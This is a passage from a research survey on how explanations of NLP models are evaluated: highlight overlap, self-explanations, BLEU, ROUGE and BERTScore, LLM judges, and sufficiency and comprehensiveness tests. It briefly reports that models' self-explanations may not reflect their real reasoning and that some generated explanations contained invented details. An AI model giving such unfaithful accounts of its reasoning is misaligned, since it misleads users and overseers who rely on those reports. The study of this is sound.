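Kamp and colleagues wanted to replace the fixed *k* with a number that suits each text and method. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on e-SNLI and applied six attribution methods to it. Two were perturbation methods, LIME and Partition SHAP (based on Shapley values). The other four were Gradient, Integrated Gradients, and a version of each that multiplies the result by the token's internal representation.

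Their rule treats the scores as a line of hills and valleys and selects the peaks. A token counts as a peak if its score is higher than those of both its neighbours and above the average for the text. To compare selections, Kamp and colleagues calculated the share of methods that had picked each token, then averaged these shares over all the tokens that at least one method had picked. For two methods this works out to

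$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1 + IOU}{2}$$

so 0.5 means no overlap at all, and a respectable-looking 0.61 corresponds to an IOU of only 0.22.

With a fixed *k*, Kamp and colleagues found that perturbation methods agreed with people better than gradient methods did. Agreement generally rose with *k*, and the gradient methods needed a larger *k* to reach a similar level. Earlier studies disagreed about which family agrees better with people, and these results partly support both sides, since plain Gradient did well. Kamp and colleagues used the same classifier and test texts for every method, so neither can explain the differences between methods. The human rankings were less stable because they ranked words by how many of three annotators had marked them, which allows only four scores, and broke the many ties at random.

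Selecting peaks gave averages from 4.5 tokens per text for Partition SHAP to 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, fairly close to the human average of four. Compared with a fixed *k* of four, it also improved the agreement of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input with the other methods, by at most 0.02. These two methods now selected about seven tokens, and longer selections agree more often by chance. Two methods picking tokens at random from a 21-token text would score about 0.55 if each picked four and about 0.60 if each picked seven.

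A year later, the same researchers tested this in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024). They shuffled each method's scores within each text and measured how well the original selection agreed with the shuffled one. Integrated Gradients agreed slightly more with its own shuffled scores (0.60) than with the other five methods (0.58 or 0.59), so selecting peaks had not brought it into agreement with them. When the researchers required peaks to exceed the average of the positive scores only, selections shrank to between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens, and every method agreed more with the other methods than with its own shuffled scores.

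Selecting peaks brings the length closer to human highlights, but it only picks out isolated words, because two neighbouring tokens can't both score higher than each other. If a person marked "worst movie I have seen", the best possible selection is "worst", "I" and "seen". Its token F1 is 0.75, but its IOU-F1 is 0, because no single word covers more than half the phrase. In 2023 Kamp and colleagues acknowledged that isolated peaks may not reflect how people group words into phrases.

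### Comparing phrases instead of words

The 2024 study examined the kinds of words each method selects to find the source of the disagreement. For Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and the combination of the two, punctuation made up roughly 10% of the top four tokens. Plain Gradient, LIME and Partition SHAP selected kinds of words closer to those people select, and their highlights also agreed more with people's.

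Noun phrases show how such preferences lower a token-level score. Kamp and colleagues examined two-word phrases of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", from which several methods had each selected at least one word. Plain Gradient selected the noun in 99% of 1,963 cases. In nearly half of those, Gradient × Input selected the determiner, and the two methods rarely selected both words. If one method marks "ships" and another marks "the", their token overlap is 0 even though they have found the same phrase.

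Kamp and colleagues therefore used a parser to divide the texts into short phrases and counted a phrase as selected if a method had picked any word in it. Average agreement between methods rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases. They compared these figures with random baselines of 0.54 and 0.57 and concluded that agreement exceeded chance by more with phrases. But those baselines assumed four selected tokens per text, whereas the agreement figures came from the peak rule, which selects more. Their shuffling test also used the peak rule, and its baselines average about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. Compared with these baselines, agreement exceeds chance by about 0.03 with either unit, so most of the increase from using phrases seems to come from having fewer, larger pieces to choose from.

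Methods agreed with people about as much on phrases as on tokens. If the methods had mostly found the right phrase but picked the wrong word in it, agreement should have been higher on phrases. Kamp and colleagues suggest that people and methods may have picked words from different parts of the sentence. Another possible explanation is that the units hardly differed, since the parser's phrases averaged only about 1.6 tokens and e-SNLI's human highlights are nearly as short. We can't infer from this experiment what would happen with film reviews, where a typical highlight is almost eight tokens long.

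### Self-explanations on short and long texts

Brandl and Eberle asked four models with public weights to classify texts and select the words or passages behind each answer. The 2026 version of their study covers three tasks. The study's kappas measure agreement between the models' self-explanations and human highlights.

| Task | Text length in tokens | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film-review sentences | 21 | about 0.4 to 0.6 |
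| Signs of forced labour in news articles | 945 | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Chance agreement doesn't explain the gap between tasks, since kappa corrects for it. Text length doesn't fully explain the gap either, because the best score on the climate texts is only half the best score on the news articles, even though the climate texts are much shorter.

The moderate film scores may be close to the level of agreement between people. Sullivan and colleagues' participants reached an average Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.3, though on full reviews instead of single sentences. A perfect score of 1 is therefore the wrong benchmark for the models.

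The length of the highlights could explain much of the shortfall on the film sentences, where people marked roughly seven of the 21 words. A model that marked three of those seven and nothing else would have a kappa of 0.50, and one that marked four would have 0.64. The film prompt asked for "individual words", which may well encourage a model to leave out the connecting words in a phrase. A score between 0.4 and 0.6 could therefore come from a model that marked too few words but no wrong ones, or from one that marked the right number and got some of them wrong.

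Differences in length explain the lowest scores on the news articles less convincingly. Annotators marked around 50 tokens in an article of average length. A model that marked only tokens the annotators had also marked would reach the top score of 0.48 with 16 or 17 tokens, and would score 0.12 with three or four. A model could also score 0.12 by marking all 50 along with so many others that its rationale covered nearly half the article. Both are possible, but it is more likely that the models and the annotators often chose different passages.

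The news prompt also asked for "parts of the text" instead of individual words. This suits long human highlights better, but it means that the film and news tests differ in prompt wording as well as in task and text length. Measuring the effect of the wording would require giving the same models the same articles with both prompts.

Brandl and Eberle also compared self-explanations with attribution rationales, which agreed less closely with human rationales. One difference is their use of stop words, which Brandl and Eberle counted in part of the forced-labour data. The figures cover only the top 5% of tokens in a faithfulness test, so they don't describe whole rationales.

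| | Share of stop words |
|---|---|
| Human rationales | 34% to 39% |
| Self-explanations | 35% to 38% |
| Attribution rationales | 12% to 25% |
| The texts as a whole | 38% |

Human rationales and self-explanations contain stop words at about the same rate as the articles, as one would expect from copied passages, while attribution highlights leave out many stop words. But the close match in rates between human rationales and self-explanations is weak evidence that they contain the same passages, because two passages picked at random from an article would also have similar rates.

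It is possible to work out how much the difference in stop words could cost. Suppose an attribution rationale is as long as the human one, with a share $s_a$ of stop words against the human share $s_h$. If it is otherwise as close to the human rationale as it can be, then

$$F_1 = 1 - (s_h - s_a)$$

In the table, the difference is 9 to 27 percentage points, so the highest possible F1 is between 0.73 and 0.91. The highest possible kappa is nearly the same when people mark about 5% of the text. A preference for content words can therefore noticeably lower a score, but it can't reduce strong agreement to a kappa of 0.2. It also explains none of the disagreement for self-explanations, because their share of stop words matches the human share.

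Attribution rationales also often include the start-of-text symbol, which no annotator could have highlighted. When the symbol takes one place in a seven-word rationale, the highest possible F1 falls to 0.86, compared with 0.98 for a 50-word rationale. Researchers can remove the symbol before choosing the top tokens, although its high score may accurately reflect how the model processes text.

Brandl and Eberle scored highlights only on texts that the model had classified correctly, which ensures that the human and model highlights explain the same label. But different models may then be scored on different texts, and a weak classifier may be judged mainly on easy ones. A model can also reach the correct label using evidence that no person would accept.

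### Matching highlights with the wrong label

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, controlled length differently, by telling each model to give as many phrases as people had marked in that text. They tested two sizes of Google's Gemma and one of Meta's Llama 3, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, which makes them very weak by current standards.

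The models sorted 200 titles of official food recalls into six kinds of hazard, such as biological or chemical. Experts had marked the one or two words in each title that gave the reason for the recall. The models also judged the sentiment of 200 snippets from the film reviews that Zaidan and Eisner had used. Each snippet was one to three sentences long and had up to six human highlights.

Asking a model for the right number of phrases does not control how long they are. In an example from Randl and colleagues, Llama 3 is asked for the most important phrase and returns a whole sentence, "Alas, these are only hints." An annotator might have marked only part of it.

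For the comparison, they turned each highlight into weights, with one value for marked tokens and almost 0 for the rest, and calculated Pearson's correlation with the human highlight for each text. Pearson's correlation between two yes-or-no highlights has the same kind of length ceiling as kappa, though a higher one. If the shorter highlight has $k$ tokens, all of them inside the longer one of $h$ tokens, and the text has $N$ tokens, then

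$$r = \sqrt{\frac{k(N-h)}{h(N-k)}}$$

For "worst" against "worst movie I have seen" in a 20-word text, this gives 0.40, where kappa gave 0.27.

The format also favours self-explanations over attribution methods. A self-explanation that marks the same five words as a person has a correlation of 1 with the human highlight. Suppose an attribution method gives those five words scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2, and every other word 0. It ranks the five words above all the others, so its AUPRC is 1, but its correlation with the human highlight is only 0.73 because the person's marks are all equal. Randl and colleagues acknowledge that differences in format may partly explain why self-explanations and attribution methods correlated weakly with each other.

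On the food recalls, self-explanations from all three models correlated clearly with the expert highlights, as did one attribution method, which multiplies gradients by the input. On the film snippets, self-explanations ranged from exact copies of the human highlight to no overlap with it, and the attribution methods showed no correlation with the human highlights. Format can reduce a correlation, as in the example, but can't easily remove it, so the attribution methods must have given high scores to different words from the ones people highlighted.

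Randl and colleagues attribute the contrast between the tasks to subjectivity, since judging a film requires inferring what the text leaves unstated. For the self-explanations, a simpler possible explanation is how the texts were annotated. A recall title has one or two words that could explain the hazard, whereas a film snippet may contain several good reasons for a judgement, and the annotator was not trying to mark them all. If a model quoted a good phrase that the annotator had skipped, its quote would have no overlap with the reference.

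More surprisingly, the agreement was clearest on the task where the models did worst. Their F1, averaged over the six hazards, was 0.30 to 0.36 on the recalls, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 for sentiment on the film snippets. Unlike Brandl and Eberle, Randl and colleagues do not report restricting the comparison to correctly classified texts. A model could label a salmonella recall "chemical", quote "salmonella" as its reason, and match the expert's highlight perfectly, even though the expert chose a different label. Scoring only correct answers would have removed such cases, but including them shows that a matching highlight can reveal little about a decision.

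Randl and colleagues suggest that self-explanations are the explanations that are most probable given a model's training data, and that they correlate with attribution mainly where both pick out the same obvious words. In a larger follow-up, *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) used models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks. They again found that self-explanations largely correlated with human judgement but did not fully follow the model's decision process. Greater size had evidently not removed this discrepancy, at least among the models of that period.

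### When low agreement points to a real fault

Low agreement can still be informative. If a classifier relies on a spurious cue, one that correlates with a label in the training data but has no real connection to it, its rationale should look wrong to people.

In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), which introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell whether posts came from an online discussion group about atheism or one about Christianity. It was right about 94% of the time on posts it had not seen, but only about 57% of the time on a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects. LIME's highlights included "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. A version trained without many of these cues was less accurate on the posts, at about 89%, but more accurate on the web pages, at 69%.

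Ribeiro and colleagues noticed the model's reliance on "Posting", a word in the message header, without an agreement score, but a comparison with human highlights would have pointed to it too. A person might explain the label with a word, a sentence or a paragraph, and none of these would include the header. Precision distinguishes this problem from a mere difference in length, provided that the human rationale is exhaustive enough to include any other good evidence. It is 0 for "Posting" but 1 for "worst" when the human highlight is "worst movie I have seen".

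Model highlights can have zero precision against human highlights even when the classifier is not at fault. Integrated Gradients and related methods often highlighted punctuation in e-SNLI. Kamp and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the classifier was using full stops as a shortcut, because nearly every item consists of two sentences that each end in a full stop, whatever the label. Other attribution methods applied to the same classifier also showed no preference for punctuation. Kamp and colleagues suggest that a highlighted full stop may mark the approximate position of an important phrase, in which case the fault is in the attribution method.

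An overlap score would be equally low for the headers and the full stops. The evidence against the headers was the drop in accuracy on pages without them and the improvement after Ribeiro and colleagues removed the cues. Researchers looking for spurious cues should also be wary of self-explanations, because a model that had relied on "Posting" could still quote a sentence about God when asked for its reason, and would then agree very closely with people.

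## Comparing explanations written in sentences

Free-text explanations contain no marked words, so researchers usually compare their wording with that of a human explanation. Schlegel and colleagues warn that shared words can occur without shared meaning, and vice versa. This matters even more for free-text explanations, because writers choose their own words.

In one example from *e-ViL* (Kayser and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of explanations about images, four models had to explain why a picture contradicts the sentence "The people are flying kites at the beach." The human reference is "construction site is different from the beach". The best model wrote "People cannot be flying kites while they are standing on a street", which makes the same point but shares no words with the reference. Another model wrote "People cannot be flying and flying at the same time", which is nonsense but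 shares the word "the" with the reference, so a count of shared words would rank it higher.

Conversely, explanations can share most of their words but give different reasons. *LiTEx* contrasts "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" with "Tall and short are not the same". Five of the shorter sentence's seven words also appear in the longer one, but the longer sentence points out a logical conflict, while the shorter one only contrasts the meanings of two words. Highlights can hide such differences completely. For another item, two annotators both relied on "sweatshirt" and "tank top", one because people rarely wear them together and the other because nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

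### What the metrics count

BLEU and ROUGE count shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. BLEU comes from machine translation. It takes the share of the model's n-grams that also occur in the human reference, usually for runs of one to four words, and combines the four shares:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share for runs of $n$ words, $c$ is the length of the model's text and $r$ is the length of the reference. The shares measure precision only, so the $r/c$ term lowers the score of texts shorter than the reference.

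ROUGE comes from research on summaries. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers often report each as an F1 score. In that form, ROUGE-1 is the same calculation as token F1 for highlights, except that a word can match wherever it occurs.

BERTScore allows inexact matches. The language model BERT turns each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, and the metric pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text:

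$$P = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\cos(u_i, v_j)$$

The $u_i$ are the vectors for the model's words, and the $v_j$ are the vectors for the reference's words. The cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The final score is usually the F1 of $P$ and $R$.

Suppose a person explains the label of a film review with "The reviewer liked the acting but not the plot", and two models explain the same label:

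| Model's explanation | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good performances make up for a weak story" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The reviewer liked the plot but not the acting" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The explanation that scores 0 gives the person's reason, and the other reverses it. For the reversed explanation, the four shares in BLEU are 1, 7/8, 3/7 and 1/6. Their product is 1/16, whose fourth root is 1/2. BERTScore would give the correct explanation some credit, since "performances" is close to "acting" and "story" is close to "plot". The reversed one would probably still score higher, because each of its words has an exact counterpart and only the context differs.

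*Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries (2021)* states the usual assumption that an explanation is more likely to be good the more words and n-grams it shares with the text it is compared to. Sun continues this practice, using BERTScore and SacreBLEU, a standardised version of BLEU, to estimate how plausible readers would find a model's explanations. On ComVE, a common-sense dataset, the best SacreBLEU for one group of models was 10.6 out of 100. This score is hard to judge without knowing how well one person's explanation would score against another's.

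### How well the scores match human ratings

In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) asked 85 people to explain three diagrams of causes and effects, such as a burglary or an earthquake setting off an alarm. Other people then rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers discarded explanations on which the raters disagreed, which left 142, and used top-rated explanations as the references.

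Kayser and colleagues ran a larger test with 3,566 explanations from four models, about images from the VQA-X, e-SNLI-VE and VCR datasets. Three crowd workers rated each explanation. They first answered the question themselves, then judged whether the explanation justified the answer.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and the human ratings. METEOR matches single words and can count synonyms as matches, while BLEURT is a version of BERT trained to score text.

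| Metric | Diagrams, informativeness | Diagrams, clarity | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (up to four words) | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

BERTScore and BLEURT usually correlated better with human judgments than BLEU did, but no metric correlated well. Kayser and colleagues suggest that the correlations are lowest on VCR because its explanations are more complex or speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing. If so, a single human reference is least representative of the possible explanations on VCR, which makes the metrics least reliable there.

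Part of the shortfall comes from the raters. Even after Clinciu and colleagues removed the contested explanations, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity, so no metric could have matched every rater. But the metrics clearly made some errors of their own. In one diagram, a harvest and a subsidy affect a cost, which affects whether somebody buys. A full and careful explanation of it had a median rating of 7 on both scales, while "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" had median ratings of 2 and 1.5. Both had a BERTScore of 0.20, and the bad explanation had a higher ROUGE-1 score (0.36) than the good one (0.25). BLEURT did rank them correctly.

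Metrics such as BLEU and BERTScore may mostly measure fluency. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck (2022)*, both agreed well with people's ratings of grammar, but not with their ratings of whether an explanation was sufficient or concise. People approved of a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores.

The model that scores best on automatic metrics can also differ from the one experts prefer. *Vichara (2026)* compares four language models that predict and explain the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts. Qwen2.5-7B did best on the automatic metrics, while legal experts, who rated 25 explanations from each model, favoured GPT-4o-mini. The expert ranking is also uncertain because it rests on so few explanations per model. Researchers still use automatic metrics largely because of cost. Kayser and colleagues themselves used a combination of metrics to choose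 their models' settings because human evaluation of every option was too expensive.

### Language models as judges

Asking another language model to rate explanations is cheaper than using human raters. *XAI-Arena (2026)* reports that earlier studies, on tasks such as summarisation and educational feedback, found moderate to strong correlations between model and human ratings, and that the results depend on the model used as judge and the wording of the prompt. Recent tests on explanations have produced less consistent results.

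*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity (2026)* had 12 people rate 24 explanations of software failures. Model judges' ratings agreed well with theirs on whether an explanation gave the cause and helped with a fix. The ratings agreed less on whether it was brief enough, but the 12 people were never unanimous about brevity themselves.

*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves? (2026)* found no significant correlation between three model judges and the people in its user study. The highest correlation was 0.50 (p = 0.10), for coherence. These figures imply only about 12 data points, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. The judges' disagreement with one another on trustworthiness is more worrying. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had a correlation of 0.86, while Gemma3-27B had practically none with either, so a researcher who used only Gemma would have reached different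 conclusions about which explanations deserve trust. All three judges agreed fairly well on coherence.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques (2026)* compared model judges' assessments of passages extracted from human rights cases with an expert's. Several judges reached a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, but with 30 documents the margins of error were too wide for these values to be reliable. The expert's judgements were stable, while the models often disagreed about the same document.

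### Different reasons for the same label

Comparing a model's explanation with one human reference assumes that the reference gives the reason for the label, or at least the main one. *LiTEx* tests this by sorting explanations into eight kinds. Six rely on the text, for example on a word's meaning, a logical conflict or missing information, and two rely on knowledge of the world. Of 1,002 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, each with three human explanations for the same label, 613 (61%) had explanations of more than one kind. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral pairs.

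One annotator did the sorting, but a second agreed closely on a separate sample, with a kappa of 0.86. The researchers had also split some long explanations into parts, which may have increased the number of kinds counted in some pairs. Splitting added only 102 parts, so it can have affected at most 102 pairs. Without it, at least 51% of pairs would still have had a mixture of kinds.

Some of the differences are slight. In one pair, the premise describes a person working outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that the person is near the coconuts. One explanation is that "with" implies "near", and another is that a person with the coconuts must be near them. *LiTEx* counts the first as a point about meaning and the second as knowledge of the world, but most readers would probably call them the same reason. The 61% therefore probably overstates how often people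 have really different reasons.

The similarity between people's explanations, measured by metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE-L, fell as the number of kinds of reasoning rose. So the metrics respond to differences in reasoning, at least on average. A model could score low because it gave a valid reason that the reference's writer hadn't thought of.

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) also measured how similar people's explanations are to one another, which gives a baseline for judging the similarity between human and model explanations. Four expert annotators had written 1,933 explanations for 500 sentence pairs, and four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters explained the same pairs. Zuo and colleagues compared explanations for the same label by their shared three-word sequences, their shared sequences of three parts of speech (such as determiner, adjective, noun), and the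 cosine similarity of their meanings as a language model represents them.

| Explanations compared | Three-word sequences | Parts of speech | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.529 |
| Each model with itself | 0.010 to 0.103 | 0.160 to 0.265 | 0.533 to 0.599 |
| Models with people | 0.015 to 0.028 | 0.101 to 0.129 | 0.450 to 0.515 |

Human explanations also score low when compared with each other. A model's explanation that shares 5% of its three-word sequences with a human reference matches it as closely as a second expert's explanation does.

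Zuo and colleagues conclude that the models' explanations still differ considerably from human ones. The difference is clearest in wording, where even the closest model, Llama-70B, overlapped with people about half as much as people overlapped with one another. On meaning, the same model scored 0.515, close to the human 0.529. The instructions may account for some of the difference. The models had to list every reason for each label without repeating themselves, so they would naturally add reasons that no annotator had mentioned. They also explained nearly all three labels for every pair, while people explained fewer than two on average.

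The choice of unit also affects how similar written explanations appear. In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model reason step by step about questions with several plausible answers. An automatic procedure and a person then each picked out the statements for or against each answer. On sentence pairs like those in *EVADE*, the similarity between the two sets of statements was 0.68, averaged over four measures. The researchers then replaced each statement from the automatic procedure with the closest clause-like unit in the original reasoning, which raised the similarity to 0.81. On two sets of common-sense questions, it rose from 0.79 to 0.88 and from 0.82 to 0.87. The replacement removed paraphrases and changed where statements began and ended, but it didn't search for better reasons. The size of the gain is uncertain because the comparison used ten texts per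 dataset and one annotator.

### Length and style

The models in *EVADE* wrote longer explanations than people did, averaging 16 to 22 words against 14. The extra length alone limits some scores. If a 22-word explanation contains every word of a 14-word reference, its ROUGE-1 can't exceed 0.78, by the same arithmetic that limits token F1 for highlights. BLEU falls too, because the extra words lower its precision. BLEU also penalizes explanations that are too short, removing 63% of the score at half the length of the reference. Clinciu and colleagues point out that good explanations may need to be long.

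Readers may have the opposite bias. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, collected ratings of film recommendations from 216 people and 14 language models. A language model wrote the explanations from prompts with different amounts of information about the user and the system. Longer explanations got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. Explanations that were harder to read also got higher ratings, with a correlation between ratings and reading ease of −0.31 for people and −0.53 for models.

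This doesn't prove that people like length for its own sake. The user study covered 100 explanations, 20 from each of five prompts. One prompt gave the writer only the path that the recommender had followed through its database. It produced explanations of about one sentence, which people and models both rated lowest. If those 20 were the shortest and lowest-rated, and length made no difference to ratings among the other 80, the correlation would still be 0.48. The real groups can't have separated so cleanly, but the contrast between one poor prompt and four better ones could account for much of the result.

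Clinciu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred short explanations with just enough detail, while experts wanted every reason, stated briefly. The preference for length may therefore depend on the reader and on what a longer text adds.

High ratings didn't depend on accuracy either. People gave their highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5, to explanations from a prompt that asked for transparency but contained nothing about the user's viewing history or the system's workings, so anything the explanations said about these was invented. Model judges ranked the same explanations second. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend checking facts separately, since neither people nor models reliably noticed the inventions. Human raters also agreed little with one another (alpha was at most 0.11 within any group), so "the human rating" averages quite different opinions.

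Style can change the result even when the model stays the same. Wiegreffe and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, asked people to choose between explanations by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and explanations that crowd workers had written for existing datasets. When the prompt used crowd workers' explanations as examples, people clearly preferred the human explanations on e-SNLI and on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, though GPT-3 was competitive in 36% of cases on e-SNLI and 47% on ECQA. When the researchers replaced the 115 examples with explanations they had carefully written themselves, people judged GPT-3's explanation at least as good as the human one more than half the time on all three datasets tested.

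GPT-3 had better examples to imitate but had not become better at the underlying task, and the crowd workers' explanations were evidently not hard to beat. A model that improves on a mediocre reference will lose points on any similarity metric, because it has to depart from the reference to improve on it. In *e-ViL*, crowd workers rated the human references 79 out of 100 without knowing who had written them. The best model scored 69, so the references were better but still well short of perfect.

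Examples can raise similarity scores as well as ratings. In *LiTEx*, giving GPT-4o a description of the eight kinds of reason raised its ROUGE-L against human explanations from 0.27 to 0.32 and its BLEU from 0.05 to 0.07. *LiTEx* attributes the gain to better guidance about reasoning, but the prompt also contained an example explanation of each kind, so GPT-4o may partly have picked up the annotators' phrasing. When GPT-4o was instead prompted to predict human highlights before explaining, ROUGE-L stayed at 0.27.

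### Scoring attributes separately

One response is to score an explanation's qualities separately, rather than its closeness to a reference or its overall quality. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, defined 12 attributes, including correctness, completeness, conciseness, repetition and plausibility. They used 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and another 80 from the benchmark MT-Bench. Three language models scored the answers on each attribute, and the researchers scored a sample themselves. They then used a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred, and Shapley values to measure how much each attribute contributed to the prediction.

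Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred. The finding on correctness is reassuring, but Li and colleagues define a plausible explanation as one that sounds right, whether or not it is true. People were also choosing between whole answers to mathematical questions, so they may have preferred an answer for its correct result rather than its good explanation.

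On MT-Bench, conciseness counted against an answer when GPT-4o was the judge scoring the attributes and in its favour when Gemini was. The human preferences were the same in both cases, so the judges must have applied different standards of conciseness, or their scores reflected some other quality. Li and colleagues recommend using several judges and reporting each one's results.

Separate scores reveal differences that an overall ranking hides. The early models GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude-v1 took the top three places overall. But Claude-v1 did badly on repetition, and on MT-Bench GPT-3.5-turbo beat GPT-4 on arithmetic and self-consistency.

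*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) adapts the marking rubric from education to evaluate explanations. An evaluator first checks which parts an explanation has. A "commentary" states the answer and a reason, a "justification" adds evidence, and an "argument" also tries to persuade. The evaluator then answers yes-or-no questions about up to eight qualities, such as grammar, coherence and conciseness, and rates the explanation bad if it fails any of them. Seven people and six language models wrote explanations for four tasks, including reading comprehension and essay grading. The rubric does not use the human explanations as a gold standard, so models are not marked down for giving different reasons.

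Two experts and GPT-4o evaluated 920 of the explanations and found few bad ones. When language models' explanations failed, it was almost always on conciseness, often because they repeated details from the question, while people's more often failed on coherence. A similarity score would have recorded both faults as distance from the reference. The rubric reflects its designers' view of a good explanation for an academic reader, so it also penalises the extra detail that readers of film recommendations seemed to like.

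The experts' agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.88 on the individual checks. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed the agreement measure for the rubric, so these figures aren't comparable with a kappa of the same size. Most explanations were justifications and few were bad, which makes it easy for two evaluators to agree.

Neither set of attributes can establish whether an explanation is faithful. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left out fidelity to the model's inner workings because they wanted a rubric for explanations in general, including people's. Li and colleagues do include faithfulness, but their judges had access only to the text.

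## Tests that use the rationale alone

Researchers can test what someone could do with a rationale by giving a classifier or a reader only the rationale and checking whether it is enough to reach the answer. They can also remove the rationale and see how much harder the task becomes. Similarity to a human explanation and high ratings don't show this. Because these tests need no human reference, a difference in unit between human and machine rationales can't cap the score as it caps token F1.

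### Keeping the rationale or removing it

DeYoung and colleagues included two such tests in ERASER. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives its predicted label for the text $x$, let $r$ be the rationale, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text without it. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

Sufficiency is the confidence lost when the classifier is given only the rationale, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the confidence lost when it is given everything except the rationale, so higher is better. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan apply both tests to human rationales. They subtract the sufficiency difference from 1 so that higher is better on both, and they count negative differences as 0.

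The table applies their version to the 20-word review that begins "This is the worst movie I have seen". An imaginary classifier gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the full review and 0.50 for an empty text.

| Rationale | Probability from the rationale alone | Probability without the rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "worst" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
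| "worst movie I have seen" | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| the whole review | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.45 |

The token F1 between "worst" and the five-word phrase is only 0.33, but they score almost the same here because the extra words barely affect this classifier's prediction. Comprehensiveness is low for both because the review still contains "left the cinema before it was over". But the whole review gets the best score on both tests, so comparing two methods is fair only if their rationales are about equally long.

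### How human rationales score

Carton and colleagues used six datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Tokens per text | Share in the human rationale | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Find personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 52 | 19% | Words |
| SST | Judge the sentiment of film-review snippets | 19 | 35% | Words |
| Film reviews | Judge the sentiment of full reviews | 774 | 11% | Words |
| MultiRC | Check answers to questions about a passage | 322 | 23% | Sentences |
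| FEVER | Check claims against Wikipedia | 321 | 24% | Sentences |
| e-SNLI | Relate two sentences | 21 | 25% | Words |

In WikiAttack, annotators marked the attacks, so the rationale for a harmless comment is empty or nearly empty. Carton and colleagues derived the SST rationales from people's existing sentiment ratings of every phrase, not from highlighting. They kept the phrases with stronger sentiment than any smaller phrase inside them.

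They trained four kinds of classifier on each dataset: logistic regression, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), an LSTM (an older type of neural network for text) and the pretrained language model RoBERTa. RoBERTa was the most accurate. Human rationales had comprehensiveness scores between 0.3 and 0.5 with RoBERTa, but very low scores with logistic regression and the random forest. In five of the six datasets, however, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for either of those simpler classifiers.

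The classifiers' usual level of confidence helps to explain both patterns. On SST, logistic regression often gave its predicted label a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. If it gives that label a probability of 0.5 for an empty text, an empty rationale has a sufficiency of at least 0.8, and a rationale that marks the whole text has a comprehensiveness of at most 0.2. When a classifier's confidence is this low, sufficiency is therefore high and comprehensiveness low, largely regardless of which words the rationale marks.

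Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring each change against the total confidence the classifier gains from reading the text. With $\varnothing$ for the empty input, and leaving aside the limits that keep scores between 0 and 1, their formulas reduce to

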